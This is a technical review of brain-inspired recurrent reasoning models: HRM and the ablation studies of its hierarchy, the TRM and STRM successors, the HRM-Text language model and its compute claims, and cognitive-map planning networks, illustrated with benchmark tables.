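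The table gives the scores Wang and colleagues reported. The ordinary transformer is the same size as HRM and was trained on the same data.

| Test | HRM | Ordinary transformer | Best language model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 21.0% | 34.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Sudoku accuracy that the paper describes as nearly perfect came from a model trained on the full collection of 3.8 million puzzles, although the same passage mentions 1,000 training examples. Even the 1,000-puzzle set grew to about a million, because the researchers made 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by swapping digits and rearranging rows and columns in ways that keep it valid.

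HRM differed from the ordinary transformer in both its two modules and its refinement loop with a halting rule, so comparing them could not show which was responsible for the difference in results. Unlike HRM, the language models had not trained specifically on these puzzles.

### ARC Prize's tests

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on tasks that are not available online and analysed the model's components. According to *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. This was nine points below the published score, which ARC Prize rounds to 41%, and the drop was somewhat larger than usual. A model that had only memorised the public tasks would probably have fallen to 10% or less. HRM solved 2% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

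To test the two modules, the researchers replaced them with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the refinement loop. The transformer, without any tuning, scored within about five points of HRM. With one pass, the two models performed equally well. HRM uses more computation per pass, which may account for part of its small lead.

The refinement loop had a much larger effect. Allowing two passes instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training with the loop. A model trained with 16 passes but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. The halting rule added at most a few points over a fixed 16 passes.

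These results also show that most of HRM's large advantage over the ordinary transformer in the original comparison came from repeating the computation and correcting the answer after each pass.

### Learning the test tasks one by one

Wang and colleagues trained HRM for ARC-AGI-1 on the example pairs from the 400 evaluation tasks, as well as on 560 other tasks. The training data did not include the answers to the evaluation tasks' test grids. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other tasks, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM therefore learned most of what it needed from the evaluation tasks' own examples.

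A person can find a task's rule on first seeing its examples, but HRM has to adjust its parameters over many rounds of training on altered copies of those examples. ARC Prize compares this training to writing a small program for each task and storing it in the network's parameters.

The model also needs an identifier for each task. During testing it receives only the new grid and this identifier, not the example pairs, so it must already have learned which rule the identifier stands for. HRM therefore cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier was absent from training. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that they had tried giving the model the example pairs directly. They said this worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but less well than identifiers on the small ARC set.

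*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this dependence in a simplified successor to HRM. The model solved 40% of the tasks with the correct identifiers and none with blank or random ones. Some collapse was inevitable, because a single grid gives little information about which rule to apply. The identifier serves as the task signal that a gating module needs. It is supplied from outside, although the network has to learn its meaning.

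The same study measured the effect of voting. Both HRM and its successor solve up to 1,000 altered copies of each test grid, reverse the alterations and choose the most common answers. A single attempt at the original grid succeeded on 29.25% of tasks, so voting added 10.75 points. Repeating the computation during testing added much less, raising the model's score from 38.25% after the first of its four recursion steps to 40.5% after the last.

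### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, considered HRM's biological arguments a distraction that made it hard to see which parts helped. *Less is More* replaces them with a plain description. The model has a puzzle x, a current answer y and some working notes z. One small network improves the notes six times and then the answer once:

z ← net(x + y + z)

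y ← net(y + z)

The network can distinguish its two jobs because x is present only in the first. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has two layers instead of HRM's eight, and 5 to 7 million parameters in most versions. It improved on HRM's scores, from 55.0% to 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, 74.5% to 85.3% on Maze-Hard, 40.3% to 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0% to 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The TRM paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

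The next table shows how the Sudoku score changed when Jolicoeur-Martineau altered one part of TRM at a time.

| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the parameters during training | 79.9% |
| Four layers with fewer repeats | 79.5% |
| Notes split into six parts | 77.6% |
| Attention instead of a simpler mixing layer | 74.7% |
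| A single state instead of y and z | 71.9% |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |

The training shortcut made by far the largest difference. TRM traces the error back through all seven updates of its last cycle, and loses almost 31 points if it uses only the last two, as HRM does. Wang and colleagues defended the shortcut partly because it seemed more plausible for a brain. They also relied on the states nearly reaching a fixed point, which Jolicoeur-Martineau argues is unlikely after so few updates.

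Using one network instead of two raised the score by five points. However, the two-network version had twice as many parameters, and larger networks are more prone to *overfitting*, which means memorising the training examples instead of learning something that works on new ones. The result shows that TRM does not need a second network, but it does not show whether using two smaller networks would lower the score.

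The strongest evidence for HRM's design comes from the single-state version, which scored 15.5 points lower than the version with separate y and z. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the drop to interference between the answer and the working notes, which a single state has to store together. This explanation doesn't require a hierarchy, but the best-performing model still had one state that changed often and another that changed rarely.

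### Tests without the hierarchy

Ge and colleagues, at an MIT centre for research on brains and machines, removed the hierarchy from HRM by deleting the slow module and doubling the fast one to eight layers. The new version performed as well as the original or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also observed that HRM's shortcut for training without backpropagation through time closely resembles the way engineers already trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

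*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with four other networks of similar size on Sudoku-Extreme. A transformer that refined a single state 16 times solved 51.4% of 500 test puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while a transformer that made only one pass solved almost none. Repetition was clearly essential, but the comparison between the repeating transformer and HRM is less reliable because the 51.4% came from the best of several saved versions of the transformer. The next version reported, from one round of training later, solved only 32.6%.

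Rodrigues and Kang also altered HRM's states while it was running. On Sudoku, erasing the slow state at the final pass lowered the share of correct cells by about 26 percentage points, whereas erasing the fast state at any single pass changed it by no more than one point. The slow state evidently held the developing solution. On mazes, much of that role shifted to the fast state. Replacing it with the fast state from a different maze lowered the share of outputs that were valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step on. The slow state mattered mainly when the model produced its final answer. These results do not fit the description of the slow module as a planner and the fast one as a worker, since a planner should hold the plan in both tasks.

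Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*. They rebuilt HRM, TRM and a third model in the same software and compared one shared network with two separate ones, keeping the total number of parameters equal, which the TRM experiment had not done. The shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while the separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting the Game of Life (a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules). The two were nearly equal on arithmetic. Both versions had a fast and a slow state, so the comparison tests only whether those states need separate networks.

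Details of training mattered far more. In the arithmetic task, the model is given an expression's numbers and result and must fill in the missing operators. Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept the network the same and changed only which of its updates received the error signal. In one version, the signal went back through two slow cycles with two fast updates each. In another, it went back through three slow cycles with one fast update each, so both versions covered six updates. On expressions with results larger than any in training, the first version scored 71.2% and the second 17.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is too large to ignore when judging claims about the architecture.

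Their final model, with 13.6 million parameters and one shared network, solved 98.4% of the test Sudokus. It was trained on the full set of puzzles instead of 1,000, so the score is not comparable with the 87.4% published for TRM.

### STRM: one state with many speeds

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, took the simplification further in November 2026. Their model, STRM, has one network, one state and one update rule. Each of the state's 512 channels keeps a running average of the network's outputs:

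s(next) = (1 − a) × s(now) + a × (new output)

This is the same formula as the working-memory switch of O'Reilly and Frank, except that each channel has its own fixed rate a. On Sudoku, the rates range from 1 to 1/49. A channel with a rate of 1 holds only the latest output. At a rate of 1/7, an output keeps about 1% of its original weight after 30 further updates, and at 1/49 it keeps about 54%. The model's answer comes only from the slower half of the channels. During training, Glass and colleagues also varied the rates at random from puzzle to puzzle, but this had little effect on the final score.

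STRM and TRM had the same number of parameters, used the same data and ran their networks equally often. Glass and colleagues trained each model twice on Sudoku-Extreme. At its best point in training, STRM averaged 92.1% and TRM 88.3%. By the end, STRM averaged 91.2%, but the two TRM runs had fallen to 70.0% and 84.6%. The 14.6-point gap between the TRM runs is a reason for caution about small differences between single runs, including the five points that TRM gained from merging its two networks.

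On a mixed set of six kinds of pencil puzzle, STRM scored 81.0% and TRM 73.4%. STRM also scored higher than TRM's published results on ARC-AGI-1, by 50.0% to 44.6%, and on ARC-AGI-2, by 8.3% to 7.8%, though the ARC-AGI-2 difference amounts to less than one task. The models were about equal on Maze-Hard, where Glass and colleagues had corrected an error in TRM's training data. Many of the altered mazes came with paths that did not follow the tie-breaking rule used for the test answers. With the correction, TRM reached 94.5%, compared with 85.3% in the original paper.

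Tests of STRM's parts show that its range of speeds matters:

| Version of STRM | Training puzzles solved | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Answer read from all channels | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| One rate (1/7) for all channels | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| No averaging | 99.3% | 55.0% |

Averaging at a single rate recovers most of the loss, and using a range of rates adds another nine points. All four versions solved nearly all of the training puzzles, so the slower channels helped by making the network less likely to memorise those puzzles, not by improving its fit to them. Glass and colleagues suggest that the slow module in HRM and the answer state in TRM help in the same way, by letting new results reach the output only gradually.

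### Networks, states and speeds

Much of the disagreement arises because "hierarchy" can refer to HRM's two networks, its two states or its two speeds. The table separates them.

| Version tested | Networks | States | Speeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's transformer in HRM's loop | 1 | 1 | 1 | About 5 points below HRM on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Ge and colleagues' single module | 1 | 1 | 1 | Similar to HRM |
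| Rodrigues and Kang's repeating transformer | 1 | 1 | 1 | Similar to HRM on Sudoku |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' shared network | 1 | 2 | 2 | Better than two networks on some puzzles, slightly worse on others |
| TRM | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 points above the version with two networks on Sudoku |
| TRM with a single state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15.5 points below TRM on Sudoku |
| STRM with one rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 points below STRM on Sudoku |
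| STRM | 1 | 1 | Many | 4 points above TRM on Sudoku, comparing best results |

The case for two separate networks is weak. STRM does better with a single state, so the case for two separate states is weaker than it looked after the TRM experiments. Of the three ideas, using different speeds has the best support, at least on Sudoku with 1,000 original puzzles.

It is still unclear why removing the slow module barely reduced HRM's accuracy, while removing the second state greatly reduced TRM's. HRM's training shortcut may be the reason. With the shortcut, TRM scored only 56.5%, close to HRM's 55.0%, so HRM may have been too poorly trained to benefit from two speeds. If the main benefit of slow channels is to prevent memorisation, they should also matter less when training puzzles are plentiful. Comparing one-speed and multi-speed models trained on the full 3.8 million Sudokus would test this.

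Evidence that different speeds help does not necessarily support copying the cortex. Engineers built recurrent networks with several speeds long before HRM, such as the Clockwork RNN of 2014, and STRM's fixed running averages are a standard mathematical tool. The brain may have led Wang and colleagues to a useful feature, but the successful versions use it without most of the brain-like anatomy.

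### How far the skill extends

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM, which has learned to solve very hard Sudokus, can fail on a puzzle with a single blank cell. They trace the failure to the fixed-point assumption, because the model does not reliably stay at a correct solution after reaching it. They also found that its answers tend to become correct suddenly at one step instead of improving steadily, and conclude that HRM appears to be "guessing".

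The skill does not carry over to other grid sizes either. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), an HRM trained on standard 9×9 Sudokus solved 63.5% of new ones but none of the much easier 4×4 puzzles, which follow the same rules. It could not process 16×16 puzzles.

HRM and TRM also need separate training for Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, and the best design depends on the puzzle. The version of TRM without attention solved 87.4% of the Sudokus but none of the mazes. The version with attention solved 85.3% of the mazes and 74.7% of the Sudokus. On ARC-AGI, one network handles hundreds of different rules, but only for tasks whose examples and identifiers were in its training data.

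## The hierarchical design in a language model

In May 2026 the company behind HRM adapted the model's design from puzzles such as Sudoku, which have a fixed grid and one right answer, to open-ended text. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with about 1 billion parameters that cost about $1,500 to train from scratch. On several standard tests it matched or beat open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. However, the researchers had changed the training method as well as the network, and in their own control experiments most of the improvement came from the training method.

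### How HRM-Text works

HRM-Text keeps HRM's fast and slow modules, but each is now a stack of 16 transformer layers. The slow state starts as the text itself, encoded as numbers, and the fast state starts from a fixed value. The model goes through the following cycle twice:

fast state ← F(fast state + slow state), three times

slow state ← S(slow state + fast state), once

This makes eight updates of 16 layers each, so the model runs 128 layers while storing only 32. It then predicts the next token from the slow state. It has no halting rule, so every token gets all eight updates.

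Repeating the same layers this often can make training unstable, because the numbers inside the network may grow with each repeat. Wang and colleagues therefore rescale each module's output after every update. They also relax HRM's training shortcut, which sends the error signal back through only the last two updates. Their training starts with the same limit but extends it to the last five updates as it progresses.

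Developers usually train a language model first on a vast amount of raw text, where it learns to predict every token. HRM-Text trains only on pairs of instructions and responses, and only its predictions of the response count. If q is the instruction and a is the response, the model minimises

−log P(a | q)

This penalty is small when the model gives the correct response a high probability. Ordinary training on the same pairs would also penalise errors in predicting the instruction, which the user always supplies.

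The last change lets all the instruction's tokens attend to one another in both directions. Ordinary language models limit each token's attention to earlier tokens, because otherwise they could see the text they have to predict. HRM-Text never has to predict the instruction, so it doesn't need that limit there. If a prompt contains a passage followed by a question, the model can use the question while processing the passage. This attention pattern, called PrefixLM, and the practice of scoring only the response both come from earlier work on transformers, not from neuroscience.

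### Cost and test scores

Training took 46 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to $1,472 at $2 per chip-hour. The data contained 40 billion unique tokens, and the model processed 60 billion in total because some were repeated.

The next table compares the scores, in percent, of HRM-Text and four ordinary open models. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and ARC-C has school science questions (it is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). DROP has questions about a given passage, GSM8K has school-level math word problems, and MATH has competition problems.

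| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (HRM-Text = 1) | MMLU | ARC-C | DROP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 0.06 trillion | 1 | 60.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 36 trillion | 432 | 64.5 | 81.0 | 30.8 | 53.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | 162 | 58.0 | 69.1 | 45.2 | 77.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 96 | 59.6 | 56.2 | 60.1 | 38.4 | 24.2 |
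| Olmo 3 7B | 6 trillion | 252 | 65.8 | 81.6 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 40.0 |

HRM-Text did best on mathematics and reading comprehension. It was weaker on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, where it scored 63.4 to Gemma's 77.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad factual knowledge depends more on a model's size and the range of its data.

Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mimir*, tested HRM-Text and obtained similar scores, including 84.8 on GSM8K and 56.0 on MATH. But they found much higher scores for a rival, Qwen3.5 2B, which reached 73.7 on GSM8K and 55.7 on MATH, compared with 53.0 and 34.2 in the original comparison. The newer scores reduce HRM-Text's large lead on MATH to 0.3 points. The two groups may have used different prompts or different versions of Qwen.

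### The training method and the network

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each change by starting with a plain 1-billion-parameter transformer. They trained it on the same instruction–response data, but with the usual objective and one-way attention. They then introduced the new objective, the new attention mask and the hierarchical network in turn, keeping training compute equal.

| Test | Plain transformer | Gain from objective and mask | Further gain from hierarchical network | HRM-Text | Gain from hierarchical network if added first |
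|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40.55 | 12.60 | 7.58 | 60.73 | 3.13 |
| GSM8K | 48.37 | 26.69 | 9.47 | 84.53 | 17.82 |
| MATH | 35.44 | 12.92 | 7.80 | 56.16 | 8.88 |
| DROP | 38.24 | 37.06 | 6.91 | 82.21 | 4.50 |

When the training method is changed before the network, as the researchers did, it accounts for 62% of the improvement on MMLU and MATH, 74% on GSM8K and 84% on DROP. The last column shows how much the hierarchical network adds when it is introduced first, with the usual objective and mask. In that order, the network's share rises from about a quarter to almost half on GSM8K but falls to 16% on MMLU. The split therefore depends on the order, but the network never accounts for more than half of the improvement on these four tests.

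Some of the gain from the training method may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The plain transformer scored only 39.94% on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. On DROP, the attention mask alone added 21 points to the transformer's score, probably because it let the model use the question while processing the passage.

With the new objective and mask but no hierarchy, the transformer scored 75.30 on DROP, 75.06 on GSM8K and 48.36 on MATH. It beat Olmo 3 7B on two of these tests and nearly matched it on the third, also with about 1/250 of the training compute. Most of HRM-Text's apparent efficiency therefore does not require the brain-inspired hierarchy. The ablation does not show how much of the efficiency comes from the choice of data, because every version trained on instruction–response pairs.

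### Looped and larger transformers

The plain 1-billion-parameter transformer uses less compute per token, so it had to process 170 billion tokens to match HRM-Text's total compute. Only 40 billion unique tokens were available, so it processed much of the data several times. Two transformers with 3 billion parameters are a useful second control because they processed the same 60 billion tokens as HRM-Text and used about 10% more compute. The better of the two on MMLU scored 56.67, about four points below HRM-Text.

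Wang and colleagues also tested a looped transformer and another repeating design called RINS. All the models in the table below used the new objective and mask.

| Model | Training compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer 3B, wide | 1.1 | 74.04 |
| Transformer 1B | 1.0 | 75.30 |
| Looped transformer 1B | 1.0 | 76.20 |
| Transformer 3B, deep | 1.1 | 76.95 |
| RINS 1B | 1.1 | 79.92 |
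| HRM-Text 1B | 1.0 | 82.21 |

RINS closes two-thirds of the score gap between the plain 1-billion-parameter transformer and HRM-Text, but HRM-Text still scores 2.3 points higher than RINS with slightly less compute. This is the most direct evidence that HRM-Text's hierarchical design is better for language than other ways of repeating layers.

The researchers also tested a single network that did the work of both modules, as in the Tiny Recursive Model. At 0.6 billion parameters and with the same schedule of updates, it scored about the same as the two-module design on GSM8K and MATH but used twice the compute, because it runs all its layers at every update while HRM-Text runs only half of them. At 1 billion parameters, the researchers cut the single network's updates to keep compute similar, and its training became unstable. Separate modules therefore have a clearer practical advantage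 in language modeling than they had on puzzles.

### Two speeds or one

An April 2026 experiment, reported in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026), seems to give much stronger support to the hierarchy. It compared two networks of about 1.2 billion parameters, both trained on ordinary web text. One ran the same transformer block 12 times. The other ran a fast block 12 times and a slow block after every third step. Han measured prediction error as the average of −ln(p), in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

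After 10,000 training steps, the flat network's error was about 7.6 nats and the two-speed network's was 4.18. At those error levels, the flat network typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,000, and the two-speed network about 1 in 65. Changing the flat network's size, learning rate and starting values hardly helped, and Han concludes that repetition needs an internal hierarchy to work.

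This flat network seems to have trained unusually badly. At 1.2 billion parameters it started with an error of 139 nats, although guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens would give only 10.8. A version with 474 million parameters reached a lower error than the larger ones, 6.4 nats. The two-speed network also had gates that limited how far each step could change its state, so the slow block was not the only difference between the two designs.

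Repetition without a hierarchy has worked well in other models. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained looped models with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens. A looped model with a single state scored 59.5% on GSM8K, about twice the 29.1% of an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. The researchers then gave the looped model separate fast and slow states, without changing the number of parameters or repeats. Its scores rose by more than one point on three of ten tests and fell by more than one point on three others, including a 7.2-point drop on competition mathematics. However, both states shared one network, and the researchers have not yet reported results for separate modules like those in HRM-Text.

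Han's two-speed network also performed much closer to an ordinary transformer than to the flat network. With the same fixed settings across three random seeds, it was 0.20 nats worse than a four-layer transformer of similar size. When Han tried eight combinations of learning rate and warm-up for each design, the two-speed network's best result was 0.23 nats better than the transformer's, but this test used only one seed. The two-speed network also generated text about five times more slowly. Han says the design halves the memory needed for weights, but in his own figures the two models have nearly the same number of parameters and use similar amounts of memory.

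Another of Han's tests raises doubts about whether different speeds help. The network had an error of 4.08 nats when its slow block ran after every fast step, and 4.20 when it ran after every third. The version with the lower error also ran only 4 fast steps instead of 12. Han notes that the error signal covered a larger share of that version's steps, which may explain part of the difference.

*LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a model that handles both images and text. The team started from HRM-Text's code and data, added more text and then trained the model on images. One version ran the fast module three times and the slow module once. Another alternated between them, running each twice. Both ran 64 layers in total, but the alternating version did better on all five tests reported. In language and vision, the benefit may come more from alternating between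 two separate modules than from running them at different speeds, which was the best-supported part of the hierarchical design on Sudoku.

The full model of Qian and colleagues ran the fast module six times and the slow module twice. Given the same amount of data, it beat an ordinary transformer with the same number of stored layers on all eight tests. It also beat two ordinary 4-billion-parameter models on five of the eight, with somewhat less compute. The comparison did not include a looped model with only one module, so these results support repetition in general rather than the two-module design specifically.

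### What the compute ratio leaves out

Wang and colleagues report that HRM-Text used 96 to 432 times less training compute than the ordinary open models in their comparison, and roughly 100 to 900 times fewer tokens. The token ratio is based only on the 40 billion unique tokens in HRM-Text's training. If all 60 billion tokens the model processed are counted, the ratio falls to between 67 and 600.

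More importantly, the compute ratio excludes the compute used by the larger models that wrote some of the training data. For example, OpenMathInstruct-2, one of the mathematics sources, consists largely of solutions written by a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Other sources contain Wikipedia material rewritten by language models, or answers from reasoning models with the reasoning removed. Wang and colleagues label such sources "synth", and they make up about 18% of the initial collection of 176.5 billion tokens.

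The share in the training mixture is probably larger, because the researchers sharply limited how much they took from the biggest source of ordinary instructions. If the documents they kept were of average length, the "synth" sources supplied around 12 billion of the 40 billion unique tokens, or about 30%. This estimate is rough because some of these sources also include human-written problems. The $1,500 excludes the cost of training the larger models and running them to write the answers. Some rival models also learned from machine-written text, but HRM-Text had no earlier stage of training on raw text.

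The training data also resembles the tests. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues say it is mostly multiple-choice and classification tasks. The largest source, FLAN, turns existing language datasets into instructions, including training questions from ARC, BoolQ, DROP, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Training on such questions is legitimate, but it prepares a model for these tests better than general web text does. The plain transformers in the ablation used the same data, so this advantage affects only the comparison with outside models.

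Wang and colleagues checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data. They found a statistically significant effect only on DROP, and only with one of two measures of overlap. The effect was small, with the model scoring 81.1 on the questions with no overlap and 82.2 overall. This check detects copied text, so it cannot measure the benefit of practising on similar questions.

The compute used to train the rival models also went toward abilities that these tests do not cover. According to Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the notes published with the model, HRM-Text is a starting point for further training, not a finished assistant. It works mainly in English, was trained without code datasets and performs best when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues found that it scored zero on HumanEval, a programming test.

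HRM-Text also needs more computation for each answer, because it runs its stored layers four times on average. Its computation per token is therefore closer to that of an ordinary model with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that a halting rule could avoid some of this extra computation on easy prompts.

The paper includes no hierarchical model above 1 billion parameters. A saving at this size might grow, shrink or disappear in larger models, and finding out would require a comparison at several sizes.

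### Mimir and CosmicFish-HRM

Mimir, released in August 2026, scales the design to 1.78 billion parameters. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues trained it in English and Danish, using only data that met their legal criteria. The improved version, Mimir v1.5, averaged 77.8 on seven English tests, compared with 66.1 for HRM-Text and 77.1 for Qwen3.5 9B. It also had the highest Danish average of the models tested. On mathematics and code it averaged 71.1, well below Qwen3.5 9B's 85.8, and on MATH it scored lower than HRM-Text.

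These results show that another group can train a capable model with this design, and that HRM-Text's inability to write code came from its data. They do not show how much the hierarchy helped, because the researchers did not train an ordinary transformer on the same data. Mimir also processed more than ten times as many tokens as HRM-Text. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model, generated and checked part of the training data. It replaced flawed answers in 46% of the roughly one million conversations in one English collection.

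Schneider-Kamp and colleagues also varied the update schedule of the first version of Mimir after training. The usual schedule, two cycles that each have three fast updates and one slow update, scored 86.7% on GSM8K. With four fast updates per cycle the score was 84.8%, and with two it was 81.1%. Changing the number of cycles reduced the score to 0% with one cycle and 0.5% with three. A user therefore cannot make this model reason better just by running it for longer. Mimir's speed is similar to that of an ordinary model with as many layers as Mimir runs.

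*CosmicFish-HRM* (Lakkapragada, May 2026) tests whether a much smaller language model can adjust how many reasoning steps it takes. The model has 83 million parameters, with fast and slow modules placed between ordinary transformer layers. A learned halting rule sets the number of steps, up to 16. The model scored 26.2% on HellaSwag and 58.1% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. An earlier CosmicFish model with 90 million parameters and no reasoning module scored 27.9% and 59.8%, and the other ordinary models in the comparison also did better on both tests.

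Lakkapragada suggests that the extra modules take up too much of such a small model and might be worthwhile in a larger one. He also reports that harder prompts tend to trigger more steps. Completing "The capital of France is" took 2.8 steps on average, while a well-known trick question about the price of a bat and a ball took 8.4. But an instruction-tuned version used 15 steps per token to answer "Hello", and 10.5 to answer, incorrectly, that 5 + 5 is 25. The number of steps is therefore not a reliable measure of difficulty, and more steps did not ensure a correct answer.

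## Planning and recognition with cognitive maps and cortical columns

Two other brain-inspired designs are based on how the brain represents space, and are intended for robots and small devices instead of language. A planning model from Graz University of Technology in Austria uses a learned map to find its way to a goal. Monty, from the non-profit Thousand Brains Project in California, recognises objects by moving a sensor over them. Both learn from few examples, though how impressive that is depends on how much information their designers gave them in advance, such as the exact position of a robot or sensor.

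### A map that points towards the goal

A *cognitive map* is an internal representation of how places or situations relate to one another. In experiments Edward Tolman published in 1948, rats learned the structure of mazes without any reward. Rodents also take shortcuts they have never explored, and people seem to use similar maps to move between abstract concepts. Much of the evidence comes from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation.

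Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024), in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, built a small network that learns such a map. It gives every state of a problem a position s and every action a direction v, each a list of about 1,000 numbers. As the network explores, it adjusts both lists so that

s(next) ≈ s(now) + v(action)

A two-dimensional map shows how the network learns. The network is at (0, 0), its direction for "right" is (0.5, 0), and the place it reaches by moving right has the position (1, 0). Its prediction is therefore wrong by (0.5, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the direction changes to (0.55, 0) and the position to (0.95, 0), which reduces the error to (0.4, 0). The network needs no rewards or correct answers to learn this way, and it has no stack of layers to send an error signal back through.

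To plan, the network scores each action by how far it points towards the goal:

usefulness = (s(goal) − s(now)) · v(action)

It then takes the available action with the highest score. This also works for distant goals. If actions A, B and C lead to the goal, the direction to the goal is roughly the sum of their three directions. Random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so A, B and C each score well and unrelated actions score close to zero.

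The next table shows a robot moving on a grid from (0, 0) to a goal at (2, 1). An obstacle that was absent during learning blocks the square at (2, 0).

| Position | Direction to the goal | Right (1, 0) | Up (0, 1) | Left (−1, 0) | Down (0, −1) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | Right |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | blocked | 1 | −1 | −1 | Up |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Right |

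The robot reaches the goal in three moves without working out a complete route. If the goal changes, only the direction to the goal has to change, and the network needs no retraining.

### Random sampling and reusable parts

In 2026, Hui Lin, Yukun Yang, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues published a more ambitious planning model in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It combines a cognitive map with two other mechanisms that Graz University of Technology (2026) says the brain also uses for planning.

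The first addition is randomness. The model generates possible next steps at random and follows one if the map shows that it leads towards the goal. In the grid example, both "right" and "up" have positive scores at the start, so repeated attempts would produce different routes. There are three shortest routes without the obstacle and two with it. A planner that can generate several routes has alternatives when conditions change.

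The second addition is a *compositional code*, which represents situations and plans as combinations of reusable parts. Suppose a puzzle has four blocks and each can go in any of ten places. A system that learned a separate code for every arrangement would need 10,000 codes, but one that combined codes for single placements would need only 40. The second system could also represent arrangements it had never seen. Stöckl and colleagues' map had no such code for abstract problems, and had to try every action in every state before it could plan reliably.

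The researchers tested the 2026 model on three tasks: navigating a two-dimensional space, navigating an abstract space with more dimensions, and assembling or taking apart a silhouette made of building blocks. The university reports success on all three, but its announcement gives no scores or baselines. The university also says the model uses much less energy than deep networks or large language models, but gives no measurement. Cohen notes in *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers* that the announcement's 20-watt figure is the brain's consumption, not the model's.

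A comparison with the energy use of a language model would mean little anyway, since the two do different jobs. The researchers say that their work is at an early stage and that they do not intend to rival large language models. They have in mind robots, vehicles and other devices with a limited power supply, where chips designed for this kind of local learning might save energy. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Brain-Inspired AI Uses Cognitive Maps*, goes further and presents the work as evidence that solving entirely new problems does not require deep networks or language models. That is true of problems that someone has already turned into states and actions, whereas a language model can start from a description in ordinary words.

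### How well the maps work

The 2024 experiments show more clearly how well a cognitive map can plan. Stöckl and colleagues compared their network with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that always finds the shortest route when given the complete graph (all states and the connections between them). Their network instead had to learn the graph from 200 random walks of 32 steps each.

| Problem | Cognitive map | Best possible |
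|---|---|---|
| Random graph of 32 states | 3.480 steps | 3.401 steps |
| The same graph, with actions of different cost | cost of 18.76 | cost of 18.00 |
| Four clusters with single links between them | 3.651 steps | 3.644 steps |

The network also matched Dijkstra's algorithm on a graph with many dead ends. These routes were already nearly as short as possible, so random sampling could hardly have shortened them, and any benefit from it would have to be greater flexibility.

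These problems are small, however. A table of the best next move for every start and goal in a 32-state graph would have 992 entries, whereas the map stores 32,000 numbers for the states alone. The table would grow with the square of the number of states, so a map could be smaller than the table on graphs with thousands of states, if 1,000 dimensions were still enough.

In a separate, more impressive experiment, the network explored a grid in which each square showed a different picture. It started with no information about what its four actions did. From only 22 paths of three steps each, it learned that the pictures formed a flat grid and that the actions were steps in four directions. It could then plan shortest routes between squares that had never appeared on the same path. One such route had four moves, three of which the network had never tried from those squares.

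Stöckl and colleagues also used the method to control a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. After 300 sequences of random movements, the robot could walk to targets 20 metres away and stopped on average less than half a metre from them. It could also chase a moving ball or flee from a pursuer without further learning, because the researchers only had to keep changing the target position.

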